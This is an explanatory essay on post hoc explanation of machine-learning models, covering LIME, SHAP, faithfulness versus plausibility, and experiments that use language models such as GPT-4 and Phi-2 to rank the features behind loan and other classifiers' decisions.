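# Language models as explainers of other models: simulating a decision and explaining the model that made it

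## What it means to explain another model's decision

An explanation of a machine-learning model's decision is an account of why the model gave a particular output for a particular input. Lenders, courts and hospitals use such models to sort people, and applicants, judges and regulators often want to know the reason for a result. For about a decade, people have usually looked for that reason with mathematical procedures that probe the model and score the parts of its input. Another way is to describe the model and its decision in a written request to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which then writes the reasons.

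The target model is the model whose decision needs explaining, and the explainer is whatever produces the explanation. A target model is a function from inputs to outputs. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, trained classifiers as typical target models, using 39,239 consumer loans from the lending platform LendingClub. Each loan is a list x of 24 features, such as the borrower's credit grade and home ownership, and a classifier returns the probability of default, p = f(x). A lender turns p into a decision by choosing a cut-off.

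Some targets hardly need an explainer. One classifier in that study is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results to get the log-odds of default, log(p/(1−p)). Anyone with the weights and the applicant's data can calculate exactly what each feature contributed. A simple model is its own best explanation, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) put it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

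Many of the models that lenders prefer are opaque. The model that Pratama and Tseng (2026) built for *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* runs each application through four collections of decision trees, 1,650 trees in all, and through a neural network. A smaller neural network then combines the five results. Nobody can look at the parameters and see why the model scored an applicant as it did. Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a model can be opaque because it is complex or because it is secret. Her example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Its owner keeps the formula private.

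Rudin advises against explaining opaque models where the stakes are high and recommends using readable ones instead. She argues that on structured data with meaningful features, the loss of accuracy is often negligible. Pratama and Tseng's results fit poorly with that view. On their test set, logistic regression wrongly flagged 570 of 5,095 good borrowers, while the ensemble wrongly flagged 40 and caught more of the defaulters. But logistic regression was the only readable model they tried, and Rudin has others in mind, such as short lists of if-then rules. In any case, opaque models are in use, and people want reasons for the models' decisions.

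### Feature attribution: LIME and SHAP

Post hoc explanation means explaining a model after training, without redesigning it to be readable. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) contrasts it with transparency, where a person understands the mechanism itself. The most common form of post hoc explanation is feature attribution, which scores how much each input feature contributed to one output. For a declined loan, the scores might show that the amount requested greatly raised the predicted probability of default and that the applicant's income slightly lowered it. US credit law requires lenders to give reasons for certain decisions, and Geng and colleagues report that financial institutions commonly use two attribution methods, LIME and SHAP.

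In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The method is local because it explains one decision at a time, and model-agnostic because it works on any target model that returns outputs. It has four steps.

1. Perturb the input. Make many altered copies z of the applicant's record x, each with some features changed. For a text classifier, the copies are versions of the text with random words missing.
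2. Query the target. Run the target on every copy and record its output f(z).
3. Fit a weighted linear model. Give each copy a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls off. Then find the linear model g that makes the weighted error, the sum of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))², as small as possible, using only a handful of features.
4. Read the coefficients of g. Each one is the attribution for its feature.

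The linear model g is a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to reproduce the target's outputs. It only has to match the target near x. If the target's output is highly nonlinear even there, no linear surrogate will fit well, though a large error on the altered copies is some indication of this.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's attributions for one message put weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The attributions showed that the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, which could not be seen from its accuracy.

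SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, starts from a base value, the output one would expect knowing nothing about the applicant, and divides the gap between that value and the actual output among the features. Suppose a classifier uses two features, income and loan amount. The base value is 0.20 and the output for this applicant is 0.80. Knowing only the income moves the expected output to 0.30, and knowing only the loan amount moves it to 0.50. If income is considered first, it accounts for 0.10 and the loan amount for the other 0.50. If the loan amount is considered first, each accounts for 0.30. SHAP averages over the two orders. This gives 0.20 to income and 0.40 to the loan amount, which add up to the gap of 0.60.

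With M features the same average is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the expected output given only the features in S. The formula is the Shapley value from game theory, which divides the winnings of a team among its members. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among additive attributions, it is the only one that satisfies three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes in a way that leaves its contribution the same or larger.

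Computing the scores exactly is rarely practical, since 24 features have almost 17 million subsets. Kernel SHAP estimates the scores from a limited number of evaluations by fitting a weighted linear model, much as LIME does but with different weights. Most target models cannot process an application with income missing, so SHAP commonly fills the gap with values from other applicants and averages the outputs.

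Both methods query the target, and the later sections depend on this fact. Each method runs f on hundreds or thousands of altered inputs and computes its scores from the outputs. If the lender switches to a classifier that ignores income, the score for income should drop to about zero, however important income may be to lending in general.

However, we can't settle every question by querying the model. On Pratama and Tseng's ensemble, LIME and SHAP agreed on eight of the ten most important features but barely agreed on their order. Home ownership ranked first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP. The two methods measure somewhat different quantities, and neither is obviously the right one.

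Rudin raises the more basic worry that a surrogate can match a target's outputs while relying on different features. Models that predict reoffending usually use age and criminal history and leave out race. Race correlates with both in the data she discusses, so a surrogate built on race could predict the target's outputs fairly well and still give a false account of how the target reached them.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

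That false account would be unfaithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. A faithful explanation of a loan classifier's decision would correctly identify which features the output depends on and how the computation uses them. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible.

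Pratama and Tseng report an explanation that was plausible but not faithful. A 34-year-old applicant with an income of $92,000 asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the ensemble put the chance of default at 94%. The researchers gave the main attributions to Phi-2, a small language model, and asked it to write them up in two or three sentences. Phi-2 attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income, home ownership and venture plans, an explanation that a busy loan officer would probably accept. According to the attributions, however, age, income and the venture purpose all lowered the risk, and by far the largest factor was the size of the loan, which Phi-2 left out. The attributions are themselves estimates, and a single case gives no error rate, but omitting the size of a loan equal to a year's income is hard to defend.

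The attributions for that applicant have the opposite fault. They are 17 signed numbers, one for each column of the encoded data, in units of probability. They are much closer to what the ensemble computes, but Pratama and Tseng concede that neither a loan officer nor an applicant reads such a list. A printout of all 1,650 trees and every network weight would be perfectly faithful, but neither of them could use it.

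Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, since an obviously bad explanation would do less harm. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and takes that explanation to be the model's real reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who could tell whether it matched the model would already understand the model. A test of faithfulness therefore has to involve the model itself. A common test removes the features an explanation marks as important and checks whether the model's output changes. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) still uses this kind of masking. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation shorter than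 the model loses something, so the useful question is whether it is faithful enough for a given purpose and range of inputs.

### Why use a language model as the explainer

Language models can do a job like this without special training because of in-context learning, an ability described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3. A user puts an instruction, and perhaps some worked examples, into the prompt, which is the text given to the model. The model then continues the pattern for a new case without any change to its weights. A prompt is called "zero-shot" if it has no examples, "one-shot" if it has one, and "few-shot" if it has several. GPT-3 had room for roughly 10 to 100 examples, and current models accept far longer prompts.

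Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. The difference matters for an explainer because a language model that reads a list of loan decisions may be working out what this particular classifier does, or it may be recognising a loan problem and recalling which factors usually affect lending decisions.

Researchers use language models to explain other models for three reasons, the most obvious being that language models can write prose. The survey *LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025) presents them as a way to turn complicated model outputs into explanations that ordinary users can follow, unlike a list of signed numbers.

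Another attraction is that a language model can work from few examples. In *In-Context Explainers*, Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023) showed a language model 16 altered inputs with the target's outputs and asked it to rank the features, whereas their standard settings for LIME and SHAP used 1,000 and 500 samples. This mainly reduces the number of examples the language model has to read, because they picked the 16 from a pool of 10,000 altered inputs, favouring those on which the target was most confident, and finding those requires running the target on the pool.

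A language model can also draw on domain knowledge. LIME has no information about what a credit grade is, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about lending. Geng and colleagues think this could produce explanations that match how credit analysts think. But the same knowledge can mislead, because it is about lending and not the target model. Pratama and Tseng suspect this caused the error in their venture loan example. In their view, Phi-2 had learned to associate young borrowers and speculative ventures with risk, and it repeated that association instead of using the figures it was given. They did not test this separately, and it would not explain the mistake about income, which people normally expect to lower risk.

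### What the explainer can see

How much an explainer must rely on general knowledge depends on its access to the target model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes levels of access in the terms most of the field uses. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights, its internal activations and its gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes very slightly. Grey-box access covers some of this. Black-box access lets an outsider choose inputs and see the model's outputs.

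An explainer with access to a model's internal states can study the computation itself. This matters most when the model is a large neural network, such as another language model, because it has far too many possible inputs to try them all. Casper and colleagues add that methods for reading internal states are still imperfect.

LIME and Kernel SHAP need only the ability to query the model on inputs the explainer chooses. The explainer can change one feature, hold the others fixed and see how the output changes, so it can separate the effects of features that normally occur together. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least this level of access, because queries give concrete evidence about the specific system under examination. Casper and colleagues think query access is not enough. No finite number of queries can guarantee how a model behaves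 on other inputs without further assumptions, and a developer who knows how an explanation method constructs its queries can build a model that produces innocent-looking explanations for harmful decisions.

An explainer may also be limited to a fixed record of past inputs and outputs. It can look for patterns, but it cannot separate the effects of features that vary together in the record. If every applicant with a low income also asked for a large loan, the record will not show which of the two the classifier penalises. The in-context explainers of Kroeger and colleagues use such a record, although the researchers made it by querying the target model on inputs near the case being explained.

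An explainer has the least evidence when it sees only one input and its output. Geng and colleagues tested language models in roughly this position, giving them an applicant's data and the classifier's result and asking which features mattered most. A single pair rules out almost nothing, since a classifier that uses only income and another that uses only loan size may both decline the same person. A language model will still give an answer, by working out what a loan classifier would probably do and why. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) asks whether this kind of answer deserves to count as an explanation when language models account for human choices.

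## Predicting, narrating and explaining a decision

A language model that reads about a declined loan can usually both guess how the classifier would treat other applicants and write reasons that sound right. Wang argues that these are separate achievements and that even together they don't amount to explaining the decision.

Decision prediction means capturing the pattern in a decision-maker's choices, and the evidence for it is accuracy on new cases. Rationale generation means producing a coherent, believable account of a choice, and the evidence for it is that readers or experts find the account plausible and informative. Decision explanation means giving an account that we have good reason to think describes what produced the choice. It needs evidence that connects the account to that source, and that a system able only to produce plausible accounts could not supply.

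A system can predict and narrate well without explaining anything. It might predict choices from correlations and then attach a well-written reason to each prediction. Even if the predictions are correct and readers like the reasons, those reasons might have nothing to do with why people chose as they did. Wang still gives language models partial credit as a useful source of hypotheses, since they may suggest mechanisms worth testing.

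### Wang's four requirements

Wang writes about human decisions because researchers now use language models to predict and account for people's choices. In one of the paper's cases, a language model predicts which gamble people will take and gives reasons such as loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Wang sets four requirements that such a model must meet to count as explaining the choices.

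1. State what the account is about. Loss aversion, a general dislike of risk and a comparison of expected values are different claims, even if all of them fit the same choices.
2. Rule out weaker rivals. A system that sees which gamble a person took and then recites textbook vocabulary may write equally convincing reasons. The evidence has to include something that such a system would fail.
3. Use evidence that suits the claim. For loss aversion, researchers can present the same gamble as a gain or as a loss and check whether choices shift as the account predicts. For a claim about attention, they can track eye movements.
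4. Claim no more than the tests covered. Success on one gambling task with one population does not show that language models explain decisions in general.

The same reasoning applies to models, because it depends only on the fact that different processes can produce the same decisions. But the evidence is easier to collect for models than for people. Researchers can't return a person to the moment before a choice, change one fact and watch again. A volunteer who answers the same question 500 times will get bored or remember earlier answers. A loan classifier can process one application 500 times with a different change on each run, and no run affects the next. Anyone who can query the model can therefore easily get the evidence that psychologists find hardest to get, and has little reason to go without it.

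People who can't query a model, such as a journalist who may have only a record of COMPAS scores, are closer to the psychologist's position. For studies based on records alone, Wang advises treating the account as a hypothesis unless the record contains some independent source of variation, and the same advice applies to the journalist.

Language models are harder to predict and explain than loan classifiers because their outputs can vary from run to run and their inputs are open-ended. Hewitt, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, note that GPT-3 classified film reviews with different accuracy depending on whether the prompt continued with "Her sentiment towards the film was" or "My overall feeling was that the movie was". They add that a single language model may behave like many separate models, so an explanation that holds for one task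 may be of little use for another. Limiting claims to what the tests covered therefore matters more for a language model than for a classifier with 24 fixed columns.

One objection to Wang's standard is that people don't meet it either. In a well-known experiment that Wang cites, experimenters secretly swapped the outcome of people's choices, and people then gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made. Wang replies that this is why psychologists treat such reports as data to check. The reply is stronger for models, because we don't have to rely on anyone's report.

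### A simulator that agrees on 950 of 1,000 decisions

An invented example shows how much predicting a decision can differ from explaining it. A lender has 1,000 applicants, each with a postcode (A or B) and an income (high or low). The target model approves everyone in postcode A and ignores income. A simulator (a person or model that tries to predict the target's outputs) predicts approval for everyone with a high income and ignores the postcode.

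| Postcode and income | Applicants | Target | Simulator | Target after income flips | Simulator after income flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, high | 475 | approve | approve | approve | decline |
| B, low | 475 | decline | decline | decline | approve |
| A, low | 25 | approve | decline | approve | approve |
| B, high | 25 | decline | approve | decline | decline |

The target and the simulator agree on 950 of the 1,000 applicants, or 95%. If everyone's income switches from high to low or from low to high, the simulator changes all of its decisions while the target changes none, so they agree on only 50.

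If the simulator's explanation correctly cites income as the basis for its own predictions, it is still wrong about the target in all 1,000 cases, including the 950 where the predictions were right. This matters even if an explanation only needs to be useful to its reader. An applicant in postcode B who is told that her income was too low might find a better-paid job and reapply, and the target would decline her again.

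Two queries per applicant would have exposed the error. The target's decision stays the same when only the income changes, but reverses when only the postcode changes.

Looking at the 50 unusual applicants would also reveal which feature the target uses. But an explainer may see only a few cases. If a prompt contains 16 applicants drawn at random, there is about a 44% chance that it includes none of the 50, and then postcode and income fit the examples equally well. The correlation in this example is stronger than in most real data. With a weaker one, a simulator that relied on a single wrong feature would disagree with the target more often. But with dozens of features, a simulator can combine several to approximate the one the target uses.

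Correlated features also cause trouble for methods that do query the target. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of computing SHAP scores. Suppose an approved applicant lives in postcode A and has a high income. The target approves half of all applicants, so the base value is 0.50, and the output for this applicant is 1. The observational method uses the correlations in the data. Of the 500 people with high incomes, 475 live in postcode A, so knowing only that the income is high raises the expected output to 0.95. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be revealed gives 0.275 to postcode and 0.225 to income. The interventional method breaks the correlation by drawing the unknown postcode from all applicants, whatever their income. Knowing the income then leaves the expected output at 0.50, so postcode gets the full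 0.50 and income gets zero.

Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on whether the application needs an explanation that is true to the model or true to the data. A score of 0.225 for a feature this classifier never uses is misleading to someone asking what the classifier depends on.

### The argument against simulated explanations

The postcode example illustrates a general argument with three premises.

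1. To explain a decision, one must identify what made a difference to the target's output.
2. Many functions match the outputs observed so far but depend on different features.
3. A simulator's reasons report, at most, what the simulator's own output depends on.

So even when a simulator's predictions match the target's decisions, the simulator's reasons don't give us good grounds for believing anything about what the target depends on. The reasons may still be true, but the match doesn't show that they are.

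A simulator's stated reasons may differ from what it actually computes, and its computation may differ from the target's. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists language models' explanations, including their written chains of reasoning, among the kinds that are often unfaithful to the computation. Correcting one mismatch does not correct the other. The simulator in the example could accurately report that it used income and still be wrong about the target, which used the postcode. A different simulator could use the postcode, predict every decision correctly and then write that income was the reason. The two errors can also cancel out, as when a simulator relies on income but writes "postcode" and so gives the true reason by luck.

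Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, find the same structure in science. Researchers train a model on a natural phenomenon, explain the model with a method such as SHAP and then draw conclusions about the phenomenon. A reliability check compares the model's predictions with what happened, and a faithfulness check compares the explanation with the model. Even perfect scores on both would not show whether the model works the way the phenomenon does. Oh and Jin list interventions on the phenomenon among the outside evidence that could help. Much the same argument applies when the simulator takes the place of the scientific model and the target takes the place of nature. The main difference is that interventions are far easier on a classifier than on the climate or the brain.

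The premise about difference-making is somewhat too strict. Suppose the target approves anyone who lives in postcode A or has a high income. For an applicant with both, changing either feature alone leaves the approval in place, so neither made a difference by itself. The right explanation is that either was enough, but it takes a third query, changing both, to find this out. Changing one feature at a time won't always reveal what a target depends on, and an explanation must identify the features, or combinations of features, on which the output depends.

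Many functions can fit the same outputs. Suppose an explainer has seen only two kinds of case, approvals for applicants from postcode A with high incomes and refusals for applicants from postcode B with low incomes. Four rules fit these cases perfectly, because the target might approve applicants who live in postcode A, who have high incomes, who meet either condition, or who meet both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem underspecification and treats it as a basic limit on studying models through inputs and outputs.

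The four rules aren't equally likely. Lenders care about income, so income is a reasonable hypothesis. But this is evidence about lenders in general, not about the particular model. No background knowledge would have suggested that the newsgroup classifier sorted messages by the word "Posting", and people often want explanations because they worry that a model is doing something odd.

A better objection is that someone could also test the simulator on altered inputs. If it still agrees with the target when incomes and postcodes change independently, the two must depend on the same things. This is right as far as behaviour goes, because two functions that agree on every possible input are the same function. Two yes-or-no features give only four inputs to check, but 24 give far too many, so any real test covers only a sample and leaves some doubt. Enough agreement under well-chosen interventions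 can still justify inferring that the target depends on the same features as the simulator. But that evidence comes from measurements on the target, and the argument was about simulators that nobody had tested in this way.

The claim that a simulator reports only what its own prediction depends on is too strong for some language models. Suppose the prompt includes a low-income applicant from postcode A whom the target model approved. A careful explainer can infer that the target does not require a high income. This inference relies on evidence about the target, not just on simulating it, and is as reliable as that evidence. The claim does hold for explainers without informative evidence, such as a language model given only one application and its result.

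### Surrogates and useful falsehoods

The same argument seems to count against LIME. Its linear model is also a stand-in for the target, and its attributions show only what the stand-in depends on. So why treat a language model differently from LIME?

One reason to trust LIME's linear model as a stand-in for the target is that it is fitted to the target's own outputs on altered inputs. In the postcode example, the only linear model that fits those outputs without error puts all its weight on postcode. LIME's stated reasons also match the linear model's computation, because the attributions are that model's coefficients. A language model's explanation could be similarly trustworthy if someone gave the language model the same query results and then checked its stated rule against further queries.

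Rudin thinks both deserve suspicion. She argues that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one would equal the original model and we could use it instead. If a surrogate agrees with the target 90% of the time, then by her reckoning a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a user can't tell which ones. The postcode example suggests that the share of wrong explanations can be much higher than the rate of disagreement, since there the agreement was 95% and all the explanations were wrong.

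Rudin's main case is an analysis of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica, whose journalists fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. They found that it depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not use race directly. She proposes calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends". Even those names would overstate what a simulated explanation based on a single decision provides, since it summarises hardly any of the target's predictions.

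However, an explanation can be shorter than the model without being wrong. The statement "Changing the postcode would have reversed this decision, and changing the income would not" is exactly true of the target in the example, but it can't replace the target because it covers only one applicant. Rudin's argument applies to explanations that try to reproduce the target's outputs over a whole range of inputs, not to true statements about part of its behaviour.

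Jacovi and Goldberg question the alternative Rudin recommends, warning that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other. Researchers had described attention mechanisms, the parts of a neural network that weight some words more heavily than others, as inherently interpretable, but later work cast doubt on whether the weights were faithful explanations. This is less of a problem for the short rule lists Rudin has in mind, which a person can follow from start to finish, but nobody has one that does what a large language model does. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the wide adoption of large language models is at odds with her advice.

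Another reply to Rudin is that false models often help people understand things. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives the example of a subway map, which misplaces the tunnels and distorts the distances but shows the right lines, stations and intersections. Páez argues that a surrogate can help in the same way if it is "true enough" for its purpose. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, discusses a related argument by the philosopher Fleisher, who holds that LIME simplifies a model much as physicists simplify nature. The ideal gas law falsely treats gas particles as if they never interact, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions barely affect the result, so ignoring them helps people see which factors matter.

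This defence works for some surrogates, but not for the simulator in the postcode example. The gas law distorts only what makes no difference, whereas the simulator replaces the one feature that does make a difference with another. Páez also requires a surrogate to be as faithful as possible, with its limits fully disclosed, and adds that reasons written in ordinary language can seem plausible without being true.

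Sullivan turns the idea into testable rules. Under the "map" rule, the explanation model must give the same output as the target on every input. Under the "elimination" rule, removing the features that the explanation marks as irrelevant must not change the target's decision. The simulator in the example would pass a relaxed map rule that required 90% agreement. It would fail elimination for every applicant, because it marks the postcode as irrelevant and changing the postcode reverses the target's decision.

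Sullivan suggests that a good idealisation may need to satisfy both rules, and finds that LIME and SHAP often fail to. In one comparison she cites, the best method only approached 85% agreement with the target. She knew of no experimental test of elimination, but Jacovi and Goldberg had already described a similar test for text, in which researchers erase the least relevant words and expect the decision to stay the same.

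### Explaining behaviour and explaining mechanism

So far, explaining a decision has meant finding out what the target's output depends on, which explains its behaviour. An explanation of mechanism describes how the target computes its output, and two models can behave identically while computing in different ways. One model might approve postcode A because it stores a list of approved postcodes. Another might calculate each postcode's distance from the city centre and approve the nearer one. Changing an applicant's postcode or income would not show which method a model uses.

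Hewitt and colleagues make a similar distinction with GPT-3, which could add small numbers after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Experiments on the prompt can show which parts of it affect the answer, but not whether the model carries out something like addition or relies on a pattern that merely correlates with it. Researchers have to study the model's internal workings to find that out.

Discussions of faithfulness often fail to distinguish the two. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests rest on an unstated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If "reasoning process" means which inputs matter and in what combinations, two models that agree on every possible input do use the same one. If it means the computation, the assumption is false, as the two postcode models show.

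Páez argues that people who change a model's inputs and watch its outputs learn only rough generalisations with a weak basis, and that to really know what it would do in other cases, they need to know how it works. That seems right for language models, since nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of their possible inputs. But it seems too strict for a classifier with two yes-or-no features, since four queries cover every possible input.

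Examining a model's internals doesn't guarantee a correct explanation either. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "brain activity" that seemed to track the people's emotions. The paper reports a similar result for a version of BERT, an early language model, with all its weights set at random. A simple classifier trained on the network's internal states as it processed 300 sentences from film reviews could predict to some extent whether a review was positive, though the network had never learned anything about sentiment. A trained network may also contain several pathways that are each enough to produce the same output, so researchers can find incompatible accounts of the mechanism that all seem to work.

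A loan applicant mostly needs an explanation of the model's behaviour, because she wants to know what would have changed the result. An explanation of the mechanism matters more to someone who wants to predict how a language model will act in situations unlike any it has been tested in.

### The replacement test

A thought experiment can distinguish a simulated explanation from a model-grounded one. The test is whether the explanation could change if the target were replaced with a model that depends on different features and the whole procedure were run again. The explainer must start with the same information, including the task description and any outputs of the target, so the new model has to give the same outputs on those cases.

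Suppose a classifier approves loans by postcode alone. A language model reads that an applicant from postcode A with a high income got a loan, and writes that the income was the reason. If the classifier were replaced with one that goes by income alone, the prompt would stay the same, so the swap could not affect the language model's answer. The explanation would now be true, but only because the classifier had changed. This is a simulated explanation. LIME starts from the same applicant and approval, but it also queries the classifier. It would put all the weight on postcode for the first classifier and all of it on income for the second, so its explanation is model-grounded.

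The test can be done without running anything, by tracing where the explainer's information comes from. It has a precedent in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which recommends analysing a randomised copy of a network with the same method and comparing the findings. If the method finds equally impressive structure in the random copy, the findings are weak evidence about the trained network.

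Jacovi and Goldberg describe a criterion that seems to conflict with this one. Under the assumption about shared reasoning, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. The two criteria are compatible if "the same decisions" means the same decisions on every possible input, because the replacement only has to match the original on the cases the explainer was given. A method that explains behaviour should give the same explanation for two models that never disagree, but be able to give different explanations for two that happened to agree on a few applicants.

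Some explanations can vary with the target more than others. Even LIME would give identical attributions for two targets that agreed on every altered copy it queried. An in-context explainer with 16 of the target's outputs in its prompt can't distinguish between targets that agree on those 16, but its answer could change for a target that disagrees on one of them. The test is also worth applying to each claim separately. A language model might correctly report that the loan amount had the largest attribution, which depends on the target, and then add that large loans strain a borrower's budget, which it would have written whatever the target.

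An explanation can pass the test without being faithful. Phi-2's account of the venture loan passes because a different ensemble would have put different attributions in the prompt, but it left out the most important factor.

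## Inferring feature importance from examples in a prompt

An in-context explainer sees some of the target model's outputs in its prompt, so its answer can change when the target does, but only an experiment can show how accurate that answer is. *Are Large Language Models Post Hoc Explainers?* (Kroeger, Ley and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and the first set of tests. It was presented at a NeurIPS workshop that year and later expanded into *In-Context Explainers*. The explainers were mainly OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do. The design of the experiments still matters because it determines what any such scores can show.

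The expanded version covers eight datasets. Five are tables of data about blood donors, criminal defendants, credit card customers, people's incomes and home equity loans. The other three contain reviews from Amazon, IMDb and Yelp. The target models for the tables are logistic regression and two neural networks, with three and six hidden layers. The target model for the reviews is a small transformer, the type of network that language models are built on, which classifies each review as positive or negative.

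### The three prompts

Perturb ICL (the letters stand for in-context learning) gives the language model 16 altered versions of the input, together with the target's outputs. For a target trained on the Blood data, which predicts whether a donor will return, the prompt reads roughly like this:

In an example prompt, a two-class model uses four features, A, B, C and D, and the prompt lists changes to one input with the resulting change in the model's output. In the first line, A rises by 0.260, B falls by 0.037, C falls by 0.287 and D rises by 0.040, and the output doesn't change. In the second, A falls by 0.302, B falls by 0.051, C rises by 0.232 and D rises by 0.156, and the output goes from 0 to 1. Fourteen similar lines follow. The language model must then explain its reasoning and, on the last line, list the four features in order of importance.

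Perturb+Guide ICL uses the same kind of data but also tells the language model how to analyse it. The language model must take one feature at a time, compare the cases where that feature rose with the cases where it fell, and rate the feature's importance from 0 to 100. It then inserts the feature into a running ranking.

Explain ICL uses only unaltered inputs. The researchers run an existing explainer, such as LIME or SHAP, on four of them. The prompt shows each of the four with the target model's output and the explainer's ranking of the features, for example "A,C,B,F,D,E". It ends with a new input and its output, and the language model fills in the missing ranking.

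### Scoring a ranking

GPT-4 writes out its reasoning, but a script extracts only the ranking on the last line, and the metrics apply only to that ranking. The experiments therefore don't test whether the reasoning is correct.

For logistic regression, the researchers can read the true ranking from the weights, by ordering the features by the absolute size of their weights. Let Eₖ be the explainer's top k features and Gₖ the true top k. Then

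feature agreement = |Eₖ ∩ Gₖ| / k

rank agreement = (number of positions from 1 to k where both rankings have the same feature) / k.

Suppose the true order of importance is A, C, B, D and the explainer answers A, B, C, D. With k = 2, the explainer has found one of the top two features, A, and put it in the right place, so feature agreement and rank agreement are both 1/2. With k = 3, it has found all three features, so feature agreement is 1, but only A is in the right place, so rank agreement is 1/3.

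A neural network has no such list of weights to compare with. For these targets, the researchers add random noise to some features and measure how far the predicted probability moves:

prediction gap on important features (PGI) = E[|f(x) − f(x′)|], with noise only in the top k features of x′

prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) = E[|f(x) − f(x′)|], with noise only in the other features of x′.

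If noise in the top two features changes the probability by 0.20 on average, and noise in the rest changes it by 0.03, then PGI is 0.20 and PGU is 0.03. A good ranking has a high PGI and a low PGU. The noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each average uses 10,000 noisy copies. For reviews, the metrics delete words instead of adding noise.

The published scores for the two perturbation prompts are areas under the curve over k = 1, 2 and 3, where 1 means perfect agreement.

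### Results on tables and reviews

The scores below, from the first version of the study, are for GPT-4 explaining logistic regression. Each cell gives feature agreement, then rank agreement, both averaged over 100 test cases. Perturb+Guide ICL was called "Instruction-based ICL" in that version.

| Dataset (features) | LIME, 1,000 samples | Perturb ICL | Perturb+Guide ICL | SHAP | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
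| Blood (4) | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.790 / 0.656 | 0.802 / 0.578 | 0.723 / 0.556 | 0.502 / 0.232 |
| Recidivism (6) | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.744 / 0.084 | 0.811 / 0.478 | 0.473 / 0.217 | 0.308 / 0.127 |
| Credit (10) | 0.988 / 0.985 | 0.609 / 0.595 | 0.628 / 0.587 | 0.212 / 0.161 | 0.173 / 0.095 |
| Adult (13) | 0.963 / 0.953 | 0.589 / 0.516 | 0.748 / 0.716 | 0.387 / 0.150 | 0.130 / 0.053 |

GPT-4 did much better than chance but much worse than LIME with its usual 1,000 samples. Ranking features by their gradients was almost perfect on all four datasets. When LIME had only 16 samples, as GPT-4 did, GPT-4 did about as well as LIME in the expanded version and better in the first version.

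A ranking that gets the first feature right and misses the second and third completely scores 0.583 on both metrics. GPT-4's average scores on Credit are barely higher, so it seems to have found the most important feature nearly every time and little else. On Recidivism, its average scores are almost exactly the 0.75 and 0.083 it would get by swapping the top two features in every case and getting the third right. Kroeger and colleagues explain that this classifier's two largest weights are almost equal and that GPT-4 tended to list the two features alphabetically. Their main result is that the language models identified the most important feature 72% of the time, and they report that performance falls as the ranking gets longer.

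On the neural networks, GPT-4 looks much closer to LIME. For the three-layer network on Adult, PGI was 0.216 for Perturb ICL, 0.229 for LIME and 0.064 for a random order. On Credit, the corresponding figures were 0.170, 0.173 and 0.053. But when one feature dominates, an explanation can have a high PGI even if it gets the other features wrong. On the logistic regression for Credit, Perturb ICL had 98% of LIME's PGI even though its feature agreement was only 0.609. Matching LIME on PGI is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 recovered more than the main feature.

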